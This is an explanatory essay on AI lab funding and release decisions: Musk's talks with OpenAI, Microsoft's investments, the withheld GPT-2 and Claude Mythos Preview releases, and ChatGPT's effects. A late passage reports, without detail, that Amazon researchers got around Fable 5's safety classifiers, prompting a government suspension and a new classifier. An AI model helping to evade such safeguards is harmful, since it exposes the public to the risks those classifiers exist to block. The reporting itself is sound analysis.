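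The talks continued anyway, and by early September Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares. On September 13 he proposed a board to which he could appoint four members, with three seats for the other three founders. In its commentary, OpenAI quotes him as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but omits the rest of the sentence, "but this will change quickly", which appears in the full email further down the page. Musk expected the board to grow to about 16 people, which would reduce his influence to about 25%. His wealth manager registered a company for the planned for-profit on September 15.

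Five days later Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. They admitted they hadn't seriously considered the consequences of success because doing so had seemed arrogant. They also told Altman they couldn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. He told them to start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying.

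### How funders responded to the win

Nadella congratulated the founders on the day of the match. Within weeks, Altman asked him for a partnership on the five-player game. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes Altman's estimate that the project would need about $300 million of computing at Microsoft's list prices, most of which OpenAI couldn't pay for.

The win doesn't clearly explain the size of this request. Microsoft's list price was $1.15 per GPU per hour, so the 10,000 servers discussed in June would have cost about $100 million a year even with only one GPU in each. A three-year agreement, like the one OpenAI already had, would have cost roughly $300 million. Altman may have been repeating the June request with the win to support it.

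Microsoft's executives turned the request down. They had sold OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million in 2016, expecting to lose $15 million over three years, and OpenAI was using up its allowance in half that time. Jason Zander, a senior executive, calculated that the new agreement would cost the company about $150 million and called it a "non-starter". He thought publicity from Altman and Musk would help sales, and he was willing to treat a reasonable loss as a marketing expense. But Microsoft's marketing staff had understood from Nadella that the company didn't want to promote machines beating humans, which was what OpenAI was offering. Altman then suggested working with Microsoft's Xbox games division, which was interested but wouldn't cover the $35 million to $50 million he needed. OpenAI bought computing for the project from Google instead.

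In January 2018 Nadella told colleagues that Musk was saying OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was highly sceptical and couldn't see much benefit to Microsoft's brand from the work so far. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. Scott acknowledged that OpenAI was gaining credibility among AI researchers very quickly. He and Zander both worried that it would move to Amazon and criticise Microsoft on its way out. Demonstrations such as the Dota match may therefore have made losing OpenAI as a customer more damaging for Microsoft, even though they didn't persuade Microsoft to pay.

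Brockman expected bigger demonstrations to make raising money easier. In private notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he guessed that the world would be "totally diff" once OpenAI had shown a robot hand and won the five-player game. He also wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't make it move faster at that point. Musk had warned him that donors would run away when they heard the $10 billion figure.

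On January 31, 2018, Musk forwarded the founders an analysis by Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, and told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The analysis showed that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, far more than any other institution. Three weeks earlier, if Nadella's account is right, Musk had been telling people that OpenAI was close to AGI.

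Brockman replied that evening that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He listed the Dota match and DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero as the two major demonstrations of working systems in the past five years. His reply is the best evidence that the match helped OpenAI with investors, but he was trying to keep a donor and gave no amounts. He also attributed the investors' interest to their belief in AGI and didn't say that Dota had persuaded them.

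He now wanted 300 employees by the end of 2019, up from the 200 in Sutskever's July memo. But by March 2019 OpenAI employed only about 100 people, fewer than the memo's target for that January.

One OpenAI donor, Gabe Newell, runs Valve, the company that makes Dota 2 and organises The International. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* reports that he gave OpenAI more than $20 million and was the only member of its informal advisory board in 2018. The article doesn't date the gift, so it could have come before or after the match.

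### The 2019 restructuring and Microsoft's investment

Musk left the board in February 2018. The next month Zilis wrote to him that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns limited to 50 times what they put in. She said the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". As a nonprofit, OpenAI had raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024), but its leaders now wanted billions.

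In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. According to a draft of the announcement, OpenAI made the change because it expected to need many billions of dollars and hadn't been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. The company's first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman, could receive at most 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, as it did in 2023. Only a minority of the board could own stakes, and members who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

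In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI would hold one last Dota tournament and then treat that line of research as complete. He also reported fast progress on language. The five-player program, which had trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, a month after the new company launched.

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July, with an option to invest another billion. In return it received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. The best evidence of Microsoft's reasons is an email that Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates in June. Confino (2024) reports in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* that rivals' progress in AI had left Scott "very, very worried". He had looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded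 the email to the company's finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest.

Nadella later testified that OpenAI's work on the GPT series of large language models had convinced him and Scott. OpenAI had announced the second model in the series in February 2019. By the time Nadella testified, ChatGPT had made those models famous, which may have affected how he remembered the decision. Scott's email predates ChatGPT, and it points to competition with Google. Neither man gave Dota as a reason, although GeekWire's account shows that both had discussed the project at length 18 months earlier.

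After the investment, major decisions at OpenAI, such as a merger or a change of structure, needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had a veto, although it had no seat on the board. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap on profits meant much, since the cap was larger than 90% of public companies.

### Musk's account and the trial

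Musk sued in 2024, saying he had given $38 million to a charity while his co-founders secretly planned to turn it into a business. His strongest evidence was Brockman's notes. In November 2017, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. Musk's fraud claim required proof that the founders had lied to him when he gave the money (Fortune, 2026). The timing of the notes was a problem for him because he had stopped his quarterly donations during earlier talks, before Brockman wrote them.

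OpenAI replied by publishing longer passages from the same notes. It also published notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something" that would still be essentially philanthropic. "B-corp" here meant a company with a public purpose. Musk's filing had quoted only the part about philanthropy. The longer passages show that Musk wanted a for-profit company too, but Brockman's admission remains. OpenAI says Brockman was worrying about a promise to remain a nonprofit, which Musk had demanded but Brockman and Sutskever never made.

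PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* argues that the exhibits largely support Musk's complaint that the others misled him, but it also supports OpenAI's complaint about his demand for control. The two complaints are compatible, because Musk could have wanted a for-profit company under his own control in September and still have had good reason to object when the others kept considering one without him in November.

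The court didn't settle the question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours before reaching its finding on May 18, 2026. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* quotes Musk calling this a "calendar technicality" and saying he would appeal.

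### What the win changed

The match probably affected the timing of the founders' negotiations more than their content. In June, Sutskever had asked for ten times as many GPUs, and in July, Brockman had proposed a for-profit company. The five-player game was also already planned. Brockman's schedule would have required talks by the end of the year even without the match, so the win seems to have brought them forward by a few months at most.

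Whether the public setting mattered is less clear. Musk had been receiving reports on the program for two months and knew that it was beating strong players. He also sent his email the same night, before donors or investors had time to respond, so their reaction can't have prompted it. But the program was improving a little every day, with no obvious moment to stop and reorganise. By choosing to announce at The International, a championship with a fixed date, Brockman and Musk may have given themselves a deadline for a decision they were already discussing.

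Brockman gave the match a larger role at the trial. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports his testimony that it convinced everyone that compute was the key and that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money for it. The emails from 2017 only partly support this. Sutskever was already convinced about compute in June, before the match. On September 22, six weeks after the match, Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever still believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Brockman was also recalling events from nearly nine years earlier, and as a defendant he benefited from an account in which research led naturally to a new structure.

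The talks prompted by the win failed, and the company that OpenAI created 19 months after the match had different investors and terms. OpenAI also lost the support of its largest donor, Musk, because the talks failed. He might have left anyway, since he wanted control and was considering a rival project at Tesla. Brockman testified that Musk's involvement depended on how likely he thought OpenAI was to succeed (Lopatto, 2026). If so, the effect of the match on him had worn off by January.

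### DeepMind's Atari results and its sale to Google

Shum suspected that Altman's interest in beating human champions came from DeepMind, a London lab founded in 2010 that had also used games to show what its methods could do. In December 2013 DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which described a neural network that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen images and the score, without being told the rules. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. In 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games, which showed the system's weaknesses more clearly. On Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long search before the player scores anything, it got 0% of the average human score.

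News of Google's purchase of DeepMind broke on January 26, 2014, about five weeks after the first paper appeared. Press reports put the price at $400 million to more than $600 million. The paper almost certainly didn't start the negotiations, because Facebook had reportedly been in talks to buy DeepMind during 2013. What DeepMind showed potential buyers in private probably mattered more, since Google could judge the work directly. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes a visit to London by senior Google researchers, one of whom asked to read DeepMind's code.

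DeepMind's sale to Google gave it the computing power that OpenAI later struggled to afford. Sutskever wrote in a July 2017 memo that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute, which was small compared with the roughly $20 billion that Google's parent company earned that year.

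DeepMind's founders also used their strong position to make an ethics board a condition of the sale, and Google agreed. Google never published a list of the board's members, and the board appears to have met only once, in 2015, at SpaceX. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted the meeting. DeepMind then spent years asking Google for more independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. After the sale, the founders had much less power to make Google keep to the arrangement.

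## Models announced but held back: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A lab can describe what a new model does without releasing it. OpenAI did this with the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it announced its capped-profit company, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both labs said they feared misuse. But a lab that warns that its model is dangerous also tells investors and customers that the model is powerful, and they can't easily check that claim without access to the model.

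### GPT-2's release in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening sentence or two, the model could continue for a page or more. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a version about 8% of that size. It withheld the full model, the training code and training text. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk.

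OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-2's limits. It admitted that staff had picked the published samples by hand. It also estimated that the model wrote something reasonable in about half its attempts on familiar topics, and said that it could do poorly on technical ones. Outsiders couldn't confirm these performance claims for the full model. OpenAI called its decision to hold back the full model an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could build the same model themselves.

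The press was blunter than OpenAI. The Verge ran the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), but OpenAI's February post never used the words "too dangerous".

The post also did not mention a staged release, which means making a model available in steps. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched to a staged release in May. By November, in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI was describing the February model as the first stage of a process it had chosen at the start.

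| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement that other labs could copy |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

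### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to understand little about the technology, and OpenAI saw no sign that they had misused it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning probably created some of the interest in misuse that it then monitored. Public forums are also a poor place to look for the most capable attackers, such as government-backed groups. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

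Four research groups studied the larger GPT-2 models before the public could use them. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect text from the model after it had been trained further. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its news stories out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

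One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full GPT-2 model was that readers might find it only slightly more convincing than its predecessor. But OpenAI had released that predecessor less than three months earlier, and when each model is judged against the last, every release makes the next one look harmless.

OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of text from the full GPT-2 model. In August OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. With a less accurate detector, most flags can be false alarms when machine-written posts are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 written by people, so only 16% of the posts it flags are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share rises to 91%.

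By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November other labs had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was finishing its staged release mainly to give the field a complete example of one. The delay therefore held back this kind of text generator for somewhat less than the official nine months.

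Researchers disagreed about whether holding back GPT-2 was worthwhile. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare around it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it as practice for research with higher stakes. A team from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington built a similar system, GROVER, and argued that labs should release strong text generators because they are the best tools for detecting fake text. OpenAI's tests partly contradicted this, since a model that couldn't generate text was a better detector than GPT-2. The GROVER team also held back its own larger models at first, and the software company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models at all.

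*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some experts still recommended staged release four years later. It also gives an example of how the method can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the model itself, but someone leaked it 12 days later.

OpenAI's 2019 warning was too pessimistic about GPT-2 but reasonable about where the technology was heading. The danger it described eventually appeared with better models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its later systems. None of the operations seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

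OpenAI gave up little money by waiting to release GPT-2, because it wasn't yet selling access to language models. Its gains are harder to establish, because no document from the time links Microsoft's July 2019 investment to the decision to withhold the model.

The episode changed how OpenAI thought about releases. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked for GPT-2, since anyone motivated enough could replicate it. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it, which brought in revenue and let the company cut off abusive users. OpenAI didn't release another language model for people to download and run themselves until 2025.

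### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much more to lose by withholding a model in 2026, when its sales were running at tens of billions of dollars a year. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company didn't plan to make the model generally available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

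Anthropic let defenders use the model first through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

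Many partners had used the model for several weeks by the time the public heard of it. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Early access also let these four companies privately learn what the model could do, and it was much more informative than a staged demonstration because they could run the model on their own code.

The public had to rely mostly on documents. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In a technical report released the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so they couldn't describe them. They admitted that this made some of their claims difficult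 to verify.

As a partial substitute, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash for some of the secret findings. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the string to confirm that the text hasn't changed, because it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same hash. A hash can therefore prove that Anthropic had a particular report in April, but readers can't judge whether the flaw it describes is real or serious until they see the text. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of telling the software's owner about the flaw.

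Carlini and colleagues also reported failed attempts. On one browser test, Anthropic's previous model produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another case, the run that found an important flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers pointed out that this figure made sense only in hindsight, because they had paid just under $20,000 for a thousand runs.

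### Interest from customers, investors and governments

Within days of the announcement, Anthropic was planning to give British banks access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quotes Anthropic's regional head, Pip White, on the interest she had seen from British chief executives. By June 1, the European Union's cybersecurity agency was also due to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The next day, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

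The US government was among the first to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries* (Bellan, 2026). Anthropic says it then worked closely with officials as they developed an executive order on advanced AI and security, which came out on June 2.

There is less evidence about investors. Bellan and *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (Tech Newsday, 2026) both mention the June expansion alongside Anthropic's $65 billion funding round and its stock market filing, but neither claims that the model caused them. The model may well have helped attract investors, since some investors' own engineers had tested it, but Anthropic's sales were growing fast enough to attract them anyway.

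### Danger claims as marketing

Bruce Schneier, a widely read writer on computer security, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that reporters had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. *Behold Mythos!* considers the restricted release reasonable while security teams prepare, but reports that other observers suspected Anthropic of emphasizing safety to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology.

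The usual reply, that a lab wouldn't turn away paying customers just for publicity, is a fair argument for Anthropic's sincerity but does little to establish how good the model was. Withholding a model fails Spence's test for an informative signal because it costs a strong lab more than a weak one. A lab that could have sold $500 million of access loses that revenue by waiting, while a lab whose model nobody would buy loses nothing. A weak lab could therefore make the same announcement, but it would have much more trouble giving its model to 50 experienced organisations, since they would soon notice if it didn't work.

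The results from people who used Mythos Preview matter more than Anthropic's decision to withhold it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious. Anthropic reported both results on May 22, and it had reason to choose favorable examples.

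Its figures for open-source software are more useful because they include the model's mistakes. As of April, contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. By May, six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic itself had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious enough to be rated high or critical. The two checks may have covered different kinds of flaws, but the larger one makes the model's ratings look much less reliable. It still supports the claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. The model had rated 6,202 flaws high or critical, and if 62% of those ratings are correct, nearly 3,900 are serious.

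Schneier found it odd that developers had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to open-source developers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic explained that its 90-day disclosure period had only recently begun, that some fixes go unannounced, and that developers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. This is plausible, but it also shows how little a head start helps defenders if they can't fix flaws as fast as the model finds them.

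Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less reason than Anthropic or its partners to overstate the model's abilities. It had run similar tests on AI systems since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier ones. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on separate hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, as Quinn noted in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. No model had finished the second simulation before. The newer version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly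 in new AISI tests*.

GPT-5.5 is the most awkward comparison for Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI cites sceptics who point out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and that OpenAI released it without causing a catastrophe. This suggests that Anthropic was withholding an ability that was already close to being publicly available. But a few weeks without a visible incident can't rule out harm, because attackers need time to prepare and victims may not notice for months.

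Schneier and Anthropic were also talking about somewhat different abilities. Anthropic agreed that public models could already find many flaws, but thought Mythos Preview stood out at finding the subtlest ones and at building attacks from them. The institute's simulations support the claim about building attacks. The marketing criticism applies most strongly to the press coverage, which often said little more than that the model was too dangerous for the public.

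Anthropic gave something up, but probably less than the headline numbers suggest. It went nine weeks without putting its best model on general sale. The $100 million of free use was valued at Anthropic's prices, so providing it would have cost the company less. After using up their credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity for a general release in April. When it released a similar model in June, it said it could include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more capacity.

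### How Anthropic's release rules changed

On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. A week later it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any it had previously sold to the public. Anthropic said its safeguards were now robust enough for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from a handful of users to a public version in less than three months.

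Anthropic released Fable 5 quickly partly by accepting cruder safeguards than it wanted. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request and passed suspicious ones to an older, weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, including most questions about biology. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. Glasswing members received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the security restrictions. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Competition may also have hurried the release, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

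In the month before the launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. The model's abilities would have called for better protection even if Anthropic had not announced them. But the company had publicly made safeguards a condition of release, so releasing the model without them would have been embarrassing.

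Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Officials gave it few details of their concern, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's own warnings influenced them. The warnings had made it easier to see a small gap in the safeguards as a threat to national security, a risk Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted if the warnings were marketing.

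The government lifted the order on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to let government testers examine any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, before release. It also promised to lend the testers staff and computing power and to tell officials about serious new ways around its safeguards.

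Anthropic still decided which outside organisations could use the less restricted models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed giving that choice to a neutral board, so that testers wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over Glasswing's work. In October it instead expanded its own programme to three levels, and security professionals apply to Anthropic for access.

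## ChatGPT: a research preview that changed budgets, priorities and a board

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with far less drama than GPT-2. It called the chatbot a "research preview", made it free and asked users for feedback (OpenAI, 2022). It also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing nonsense, could change its answer when someone reworded a question, and was often long-winded. Over the next year OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled, Google merged its two main AI labs, and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days. ChatGPT contributed to all three events, although Microsoft had begun preparing its $10 billion investment months before the launch.

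### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI built ChatGPT from GPT-3.5, a language model that finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked several of the model's answers to the same message. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to give answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022 to little public notice.

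For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said ChatGPT didn't differ much from earlier models on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who led research on making AI do what its users want, pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance", though he thought the extra training on conversations had helped a great deal.

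Most of the technical result behind ChatGPT was old when the public discovered it. OpenAI had already told developers about these abilities without alarming rivals or making headlines. A free chat window, some conversational training and the resulting attention seem to have mattered more than any new ability.

OpenAI had a few hints that people would like ChatGPT. The Verge (2024) reported that about 10% of a small test group used the chatbot every day, and that two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. With two weeks left in November, Schulman decided to launch. According to The Atlantic, the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT had more than a million within days, and Heaven's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites outside analysts' estimates that it reached 100 million in January. If correct, that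 would have made it the fastest-growing internet service ever.

Investors also learned more from ChatGPT than they could have from a staged demonstration. Members of the public were trying it themselves and posting screenshots of the worst results, so OpenAI had no way to hide the failures.

### Microsoft's $10 billion

The dates don't support crediting ChatGPT with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which Fortune (2023) reported on January 23, less than eight weeks after the launch. Microsoft was already preparing to invest the $10 billion in April 2022, when Satya Nadella worried in an email to colleagues that OpenAI might outgrow Microsoft as Microsoft had once outgrown IBM. GeekWire reported the email after Musk's lawyer presented it at the 2026 trial. By October 2022 the two companies were in "advanced talks", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks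 to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Fortune (2023) reported on January 10 that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing the deal.

ChatGPT may still have raised the price of the proposed deal, which valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. SiliconANGLE reported a valuation of nearly $20 billion in a 2021 share sale, but Fortune (2023) wrote that $29 billion would more than double the company's value, which implies an earlier figure below $14.5 billion. Nobody has published a draft of the deal from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, so it is unclear how much of the increase Microsoft had already accepted.

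In addition to investing cash, Microsoft diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI because, Nadella testified, it couldn't afford to build a supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. He called the decision a "one-way door". A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, though Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero.

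Over its three investments, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, Microsoft also acquired more influence. It gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and to take part in major decisions affecting how it sold the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit board approved the 2023 agreement. Shivon Zilis, Musk's former liaison, was a director by then and voted for it.

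### From research to products

The Atlantic reported that OpenAI took computing power from its research teams to keep ChatGPT running. In February 2023 the company began selling a $20-a-month subscription, and in March it let other companies build the model into their software. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that month that ChatGPT was "a product now".

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there, Piedmont Exedra reported. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024. Her account covers several years, and OpenAI had been selling access to its models since GPT-3 in 2020, so ChatGPT sped up a change that had already begun. But OpenAI diverted compute in ChatGPT's first weeks in direct response to demand from more users than it had planned for.

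### Google's response

Google had a comparable chatbot before OpenAI did. It had shown LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, answered that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

The New York Times reported on December 21, 2022, that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had reassigned research, safety and other teams to build AI products. Pichai later said he hadn't issued a code red himself. On February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. A Google advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope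 with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet's shares fell when reporters noticed the error.

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bloomberg reported the next month that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-AI group, had overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had corrected the team's assumptions and added risks it had missed, and that Google was releasing Bard only as an experiment.

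ChatGPT's release changed Google's estimate of how much the public wanted such a chatbot and how many errors people would forgive. Google must already have known that one was possible, so its hurry to respond is better evidence of an announcement's effect than Microsoft's investment is.

On April 20, 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. ChatGPT probably brought the merger forward, but Google already had good reasons for it. The two labs had long overlapped and competed for the same chips, and Google had refused to give DeepMind more independence. The labs had also reportedly begun work together on Gemini, the model Google released that December.

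Other labs also gained funding. Amazon and Alphabet invested billions in Anthropic during 2023, and Fortune (2023) described an industry-wide frenzy that ChatGPT had started.

### What the board knew

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, joined the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI in 2021. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

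Toner repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition played at the 2026 trial. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she said she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee the company. Local News Matters (2026) connects her remark about being uninformed to the later release of GPT-4, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also connects it to ChatGPT, which fits what she said in 2024.

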